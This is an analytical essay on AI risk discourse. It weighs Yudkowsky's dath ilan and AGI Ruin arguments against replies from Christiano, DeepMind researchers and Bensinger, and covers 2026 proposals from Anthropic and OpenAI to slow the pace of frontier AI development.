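Some readers had enjoyed dath ilan as a picture of what Earth might have been, and were disappointed to learn that its average IQ is 143. One wrote that it now seemed a bit like a Mary Sue, a character too perfect to be believable. Another recalled a joke that Robert Heinlein's plan for the perfect revolution in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* starts with living on the moon and then discovering an all-seeing sentient computer.

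A high average IQ makes the most difference at the top of the range. With the usual spread of scores, about one dath ilani in 740 would have an IQ above 188, or some 1.35 million people in a population of a billion. Fewer than 20 of Earth's eight billion people would score that high if the bell curve held that far out, which nobody can check. One commenter asked why a world where the average person is like Yudkowsky should succeed at alignment when Yudkowsky himself had not. Another answered that the people at the top might succeed where the average person fails.

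Defenders reply that dath ilan's people became clever through a policy that Earth could have adopted. Governance pays smart and altruistic people to have more children and doesn't forbid anyone else to have them. On this view, dath ilan is what Earth would be like if it had started this policy several centuries ago. Geneticists estimate the gain from such selection by multiplying the heritability of a trait by how far the parents exceed the average of their generation. If heritability were one half and the parents, weighted by their number of children, averaged four IQ points above their generation, each generation would gain two points. Starting from an average of 100, it would take about 22 generations, or more than 500 years, to reach 143. So Earth may be able to become like dath ilan this way, but too slowly to help anyone who expects AGI within a lifetime.

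A commenter on the 2021 question-and-answer thread argued that cleverness might not be enough, because cleverer drug regulators would catch more errors in applications while cleverer companies would hide their errors better, leaving patients no better off. According to another comment, some bad equilibria would survive, but most would probably disappear if the average citizen understood things like basic economics and the prisoner's dilemma. A separate comment gave slow drug approvals as an example of one that would disappear, since officials could not persuade a clever public that the delays protect it.

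Whether this works depends on the kind of failure. Better-informed voters could reject a policy that survives only because they misunderstand it. Craigslist users may understand why they are stuck and still need a way to move together, because anyone who leaves alone will have nobody to trade with.

### Results without mechanisms

This is why it bothered people that the answers in the thread kept coming back to good coordination, or to everybody noticing a problem and fixing it. One reader didn't expect Yudkowsky to have solved problems that nobody on Earth has solved, but thought it would have been more honest to admit that he didn't know how dath ilan had done it, and that without this admission the answers felt almost like bragging.

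Another commenter replied that it is easier to describe what a complex system should achieve than how to build it, and that Earth's clumsy institutions may survive because they are hard to cheat. Replacing juries with expert detectives, for example, could send many innocent people to prison, even though it looks like an obvious improvement. Detectives seldom find out for certain whether a suspect they judged guilty really was, so they could grow more and more confident in bad rules of thumb. A writer who describes only the finished system never has to discover such problems, because the system is never tried on real people.

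The later stories give some more detail, and real economics has examples of a fuller answer. In an assurance contract, each person promises to join a project, or move to a new website, only if enough others promise too. If too few sign up, nobody has to do anything, so nobody risks moving alone. In a dominant assurance contract, the organizer also promises to pay those who signed if the target isn't met, so signing is worthwhile even for someone who expects the plan to fail. People on Earth can test either contract without knowing anything about dath ilan. The claim that a society would use such contracts everywhere if its people were better at coordinating is harder to test.

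### Keeping secrets from a clever public

Dath ilan's secrecy raises both practical and moral objections. A reader of the 2021 thread doubted that a society that openly repairs its own mistakes could also hide a conspiracy to hold back computing. The reader argued that in a free market the company with the fastest chips drives out the others, so everybody would have to agree not to build faster ones, which is hard to arrange subtly. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was describing dath ilan as an average inhabitant would see it, and that average people on Earth haven't heard of many important ideas either. The defender added that if intellectuals agreed a subject was dangerous, even people on the fringes might stop discussing it. Before thinking it over, however, the defender had also considered the secrecy the least realistic part of dath ilan.

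Ozy Brennan's fan fiction story *dark ilan* makes fun of the idea that such a secret would stay hidden. Its hero, Vellam, is a cheese inspector of average intelligence who works out that dath ilan is hiding AGI. He goes to live in the secret laboratory, where one person in ten discovered the conspiracy the same way. Then he notices that the cover story doesn't make sense. Ordinary dath ilani already know about self-driving cars and programs that trade in markets, which are much stronger hints about AI than ancient history would be. To hide how fast computers had improved, the leaders needed to hide only a century or two of history. The real secret involves alien superintelligences, magic and cats. Brennan's plot is no better as evidence than Yudkowsky's, but Vellam's complaint about the cover story applies to Yudkowsky's version too.

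Trust is the harder problem, because the Representatives in Yudkowsky's story have to approve enormous changes without hearing the reasons. The highest Keeper persuades them by killing herself in a way that destroys her brain, so that nobody can revive her. Yudkowsky writes in the narration that sensible people would ignore such an act, since rewarding it would favor leaders willing to die for their proposals. The Representatives are convinced anyway. One commenter called this a contradiction. Another suggested that people trust the Keepers' sanity so completely that only a terrible danger could explain her death to them. That inference makes sense if the Keepers really are sane, but on Earth the same act would be much better evidence of distress or fanaticism than of danger.

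Zack M. Davis, a blogger who has followed Yudkowsky's work since the 2000s, made a related argument about honesty during a long dispute over Yudkowsky's public remarks on gender and pronouns. In 2021 Yudkowsky had defended sometimes voicing agreement with the prevailing opinion when he did agree, in a climate where disagreeing had bad consequences. Davis replied with an older example of Yudkowsky's, in which a campaign manager has a survey that favors his candidate on every question but one and considers printing it without that question. Every line would be true, but voters would also have to ask why they were seeing those facts and not others.

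Yudkowsky had told his readers about his filter and advised them to allow for arguments they might not be hearing. The people of dath ilan can do this only in part. They know that the Keepers have secrets, but not that many of the brilliant people who seemed to burn out are working in a hidden laboratory. Davis also compared his reaction to what he called "trans" culture to Thellim's horror at finding that people in *Pride and Prejudice* never examine their own minds. He complained that Yudkowsky was pushing him toward becoming such a character. A commenter on Davis's *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* agreed with most of his views on the underlying subject, but thought he was reading far too much dishonesty into a few passing remarks. The commenter raises a fair question about how to judge Yudkowsky, but doesn't settle how the public could check a filter like the Keepers'.

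Secrecy can also go wrong when everybody means well. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, argued that people in AI safety were too quick to treat ideas as infohazards, meaning information that is dangerous to spread. Beren had seen the resulting problems firsthand and blamed ordinary social pressures and habits of thought. Beren would still generally keep quiet about a completely new technique that made AI training a hundred times faster. People can follow that rule without hiding that they work on AI or why they worry about it.

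## Does the comparison describe the AI field fairly, and does it help?

Paul Christiano, who ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity can fail at quite basic challenges, especially new ones, and that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed in easier cases. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, but its handling of COVID made him less confident.

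Yet Christiano does not believe that surviving worlds have the sort of plan Yudkowsky wants. He thinks Yudkowsky has no accurate picture of what successful plans look like in real life, and he sees no reason to defer to him on the question. Christiano was also dissatisfied with the state of planning. As he described it, people intended to wait and see whether alignment was a real problem, then learn and improve as they went. He wrote that a plan that could work on paper would leave everyone much better off if the problem turned out to be severe and arrived quickly.

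This stems from a disagreement about research. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand by building small models of alignment failures and studying weaker systems. He worries that companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but changes the scientific one much less. His reasoning here is close to that of *Inadequate Equilibria*, although he rejects the surviving-worlds test.

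Christiano also disputed item 41, in which Yudkowsky took it as a bad sign that nobody else had written such a list. Christiano replied that a report from his own center already described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which overlapped with Yudkowsky's. A commenter then mentioned having privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky asked why it was private, and whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. If they had, that would count against item 41, because people in the field would have written more than they had made public.

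In August 2022 eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, anonymously rated all 43 items. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists item 42, on the missing plan, among the four they disagreed with most. The kind of plan they imagined Yudkowsky meant did "not seem necessary for a world to survive." One respondent thought that either a plan existed or many surviving worlds had none. This view matches the case in the earlier invented numbers where only half of the survivors have a plan and lacking one is mildly bad news.

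The team disagreed about item 43. One member mostly agreed that too few people understood the risks. Another wrote that anybody with a lower estimate of doom basically has to disagree, and that there was no real argument to respond to. The second comment is fair, because item 43 relies on Yudkowsky's technical case.

The survey's eight respondents had chosen to work on alignment at an AI company, so they were unlikely to conclude that the work was hopeless. Some of them rated short summaries instead of the original text, and the summary of item 43 ("Not enough people have noticed or understood the risks") does not mention surviving worlds. Their answers to item 42 are therefore better evidence about the comparison than their answers to item 43.

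One respondent doubted Yudkowsky's claim that people are optimistic until disaster strikes, citing the FDA and overprotective parents as signs that humanity is rather averse to risk. *Inadequate Equilibria* blames the FDA for keeping a better formula from sick infants. Both judgments could be right, because a standard of evidence that is too strict for infant formula might be about right for a company building AGI.

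### The plans of 2026

Those answers describe the field of 2022, and the companies have published much more since. Fortune (2025) reported on a Google DeepMind safety paper that focuses on preventing misuse and spotting dangerous capabilities early. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called it an admirable effort but said that "much more is needed."

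In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together control the pace, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

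Anthropic has started on some of this alone. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that this wait could get longer.

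On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the companies set a shared ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, and raise it only once adequate safeguards are in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

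A shared number could help with the kind of trap Craigslist users are in. No company wants to slow down alone, and each would find it easier to hold back if it could see the others doing the same. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is. Two models that predict equally well can differ a lot in what they can do after further training or with better tools.

Item 42 would now be false if any public, written plan were enough. These plans mostly cover who inspects the companies and how fast they may go. To align an AI far more capable than people, the laboratories usually propose to advance in small steps, apply the best available methods to each model, and use that model to improve the methods for the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research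 "nebulous". He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that doubts anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The small-steps approach also closely resembles the attitude Christiano described in 2022, with more people and better tools.

No document can give the field an early start. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Lifland calls Amodei's second essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough." The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that about six more generations of models remain between the takeoff of self-improvement and the critical point, so the waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared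 Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers per hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 kilometers per hour.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can be a large sacrifice for a company in that race and still be a tiny part of the time needed to solve the problem. The economics in *Inadequate Equilibria* predicts this kind of result, since each company judges what it gives up relative to its rivals.

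Another standard in item 43 is that leaders look for flaws in their own plans. Embedded evaluators come closest to meeting this standard, because they can find faults that a company would miss or prefer not to publish. They do less to test the underlying belief that careful companies can build very powerful AI safely. Amodei writes that he holds this belief and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the belief more than he argues for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of the proposed legislation but calls the standard Anthropic sets for others "woefully inadequate".

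One part of Yudkowsky's picture is out of date. By his account, researchers who were worried in 2017 did not dare to say so, but in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies published essays about losing control of AI. OpenAI's essay, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, warns that humans might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned.

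It is also unfair to say that experts simply dismiss the problem. Rohin Shah, who argued with Yudkowsky in 2021 and now leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that no particularly compelling argument shows that AI ends up misaligned by default. He thinks the arguments make misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, and he does such work himself. His position is reasoned, though it is neither of the two replies Yudkowsky would accept, which are a solution or a proof that the problem won't arise.

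Technical progress since 2022 has gone more the way Christiano expected. He predicted that AI would improve gradually and speed up research well before any system could overpower humanity, and AI models now do much of the work of writing software. But he lost a bet to Yudkowsky on how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers have had years of practice on systems that could not kill anyone, which gives a careless world a better chance than *AGI Ruin* allows. It is still uncertain whether the same methods will work on a system that could kill people, which is the kind of system Yudkowsky's list is mainly about.

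### How much depends on society

Rob Bensinger argued in April 2023 that very little of Yudkowsky's case for doom would fail if Yudkowsky were too pessimistic about society. His post is titled *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment, not about society*. Deployment here means using a powerful AI safely and keeping others from destroying the world with one.

Bensinger says the argument needs only weak claims about society. One is that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another is that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts in proportion to how important, hard and strange a problem is. He doesn't claim to know what governments will do. He quotes Yudkowsky, who declined to make detailed predictions about them but said he was generically skeptical about political events going better than any ever has.

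Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, objected that deployment is itself part of society's response. It includes competition between companies, regulation, safety testing and decisions about what to publish. Bensinger granted some of this, writing that two people who disagree about how readily Mark Zuckerberg would put the world at risk might also disagree about whether a responsible project has 8 or 12 months to act.

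The example of the fifty companies supports Moskovitz more than Bensinger acknowledges. If each company independently had a 5 percent chance of using dangerous AGI, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. With five companies, it would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The claim about fifty companies is weak, as Bensinger says, but governments influence how many companies there are, and therefore the risk that at least one uses dangerous AGI.

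The researcher Stefan Schubert objected that whether AI causes doom depends on how society responds, and since nobody knows how it will respond, nobody should be very confident of doom. Bensinger agreed that uncertainty about society was one of his biggest reasons for hope. But he thought preventing doom was so far beyond anything civilization had managed that one could expect failure without knowing how it would happen.

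His argument also depends on how much a delay would improve the odds of survival. He wrote that a public panic might gain 5 years, or amazingly even 20, but that he would still very much expect catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has a 10 percent chance of survival without a delay and 15 percent with one. Then even a society certain to arrange the delay would face an 85 percent chance of doom, and Bensinger would be right that competence changes little. If the delay raised the chance of survival to 60 percent, society's competence would be the most important factor in the forecast.

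Yudkowsky has shifted his view on a related question, how much effort governments would have to make. In 2021 he discussed this with the researcher Richard Ngo, using a scale that ran from the Apollo program up to the two world wars. Yudkowsky thought an effort like the Second World War would begin to gain significant time, and that the world would end before governments came close to it. He later allowed that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control AI chips, because the whole supply chain runs through a single maker of lithography machines.

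Bensinger's argument affects how much one can conclude from the comparison with a better civilization. He points out that nobody can call a response inadequate without first saying what would be adequate, and that a shortage of alignment researchers proves nothing to someone who thinks alignment is easy. He also thinks the competence that would matter is far greater than the sort a panic produces. It would look more like dath ilan holding back its computers for generations and using the time well.

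### Giving up, or playing to win

"Death With Dignity" drew complaints about morale almost at once. A commenter called AI_WAIFU refused to adopt the goal, because aiming at dignity felt like giving up and would not inspire the same effort as aiming to survive. A few days later Jeffrey Ladish suggested another attitude in "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, a losing player who plays to their outs works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them is coming.

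Yudkowsky had warned against a similar-sounding attitude, assuming convenient facts because all is lost otherwise. Christiano, despite his 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky, agreed with him here. He wrote that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who bet on one particular way for it to be easy will probably pick the wrong one, so it is usually better to raise the log odds of success in general. A commenter on his post thought it was fine to focus on ensuring that the easier worlds survive, as long as the assumptions are not wildly implausible. The two attitudes differ less when people know what could save them, as a card player does who knows what is left in the deck, but alignment researchers lack that knowledge.

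Bensinger has also rejected the reading that Yudkowsky wants people to give up. When a reader summed up Yudkowsky's view as near-certain doom whatever anyone does, Bensinger replied that humanity could still survive if it got its act together in a massive way, and that it should try. His reply defends what Yudkowsky meant but doesn't answer AI_WAIFU's complaint about how the goal feels to a person who has to work toward it. Forum comments can't show how most readers felt, since a person who has lost heart may stop commenting.

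Some people responded by trying to make Earth coordinate better. The DeepMind team, which had rejected the claim about plans, listed possible consequences for its own work, including cooperation to avoid unaligned AGI through measures such as controls on computing power and norms about publishing. More than a year later, the survey's author wrote that the team was working on basically everything in that list and was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. The AI Futures Project goes further and wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

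In February 2023 Nate Soares treated civilizational inadequacy as a source of opportunities, advising people who want to help to look for places where they feel shocked that everyone's dropping the ball, and then do better. His advice generalizes the light-box experiment from *Inadequate Equilibria*. It also shares that book's weakness, because a shocked newcomer may have missed something the experts know rather than noticed something they missed.

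A low opinion of society can also lead people toward drastic plans. *AGI Ruin* calls for a "pivotal act", a large task done with an aligned AGI to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. Christiano objected that a company with enough power to do this could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see that power as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary influence on policy was unlikely to succeed by historical standards, but had a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave humanity overall. Several of the DeepMind respondents disliked the idea of a pivotal act for similar reasons. Someone who has already decided that governments are hopeless will find it hard to compare a pivotal act fairly with ordinary policy work.

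Amodei instead compares one company with another. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. A company can copy a real rival more easily than a fictional civilization, and losing good candidates gives it a stronger reason to change than falling short of a fictional standard. But a company can lead all its rivals and still be far from safe, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is. To recognize that, people need some idea of what would be good enough.
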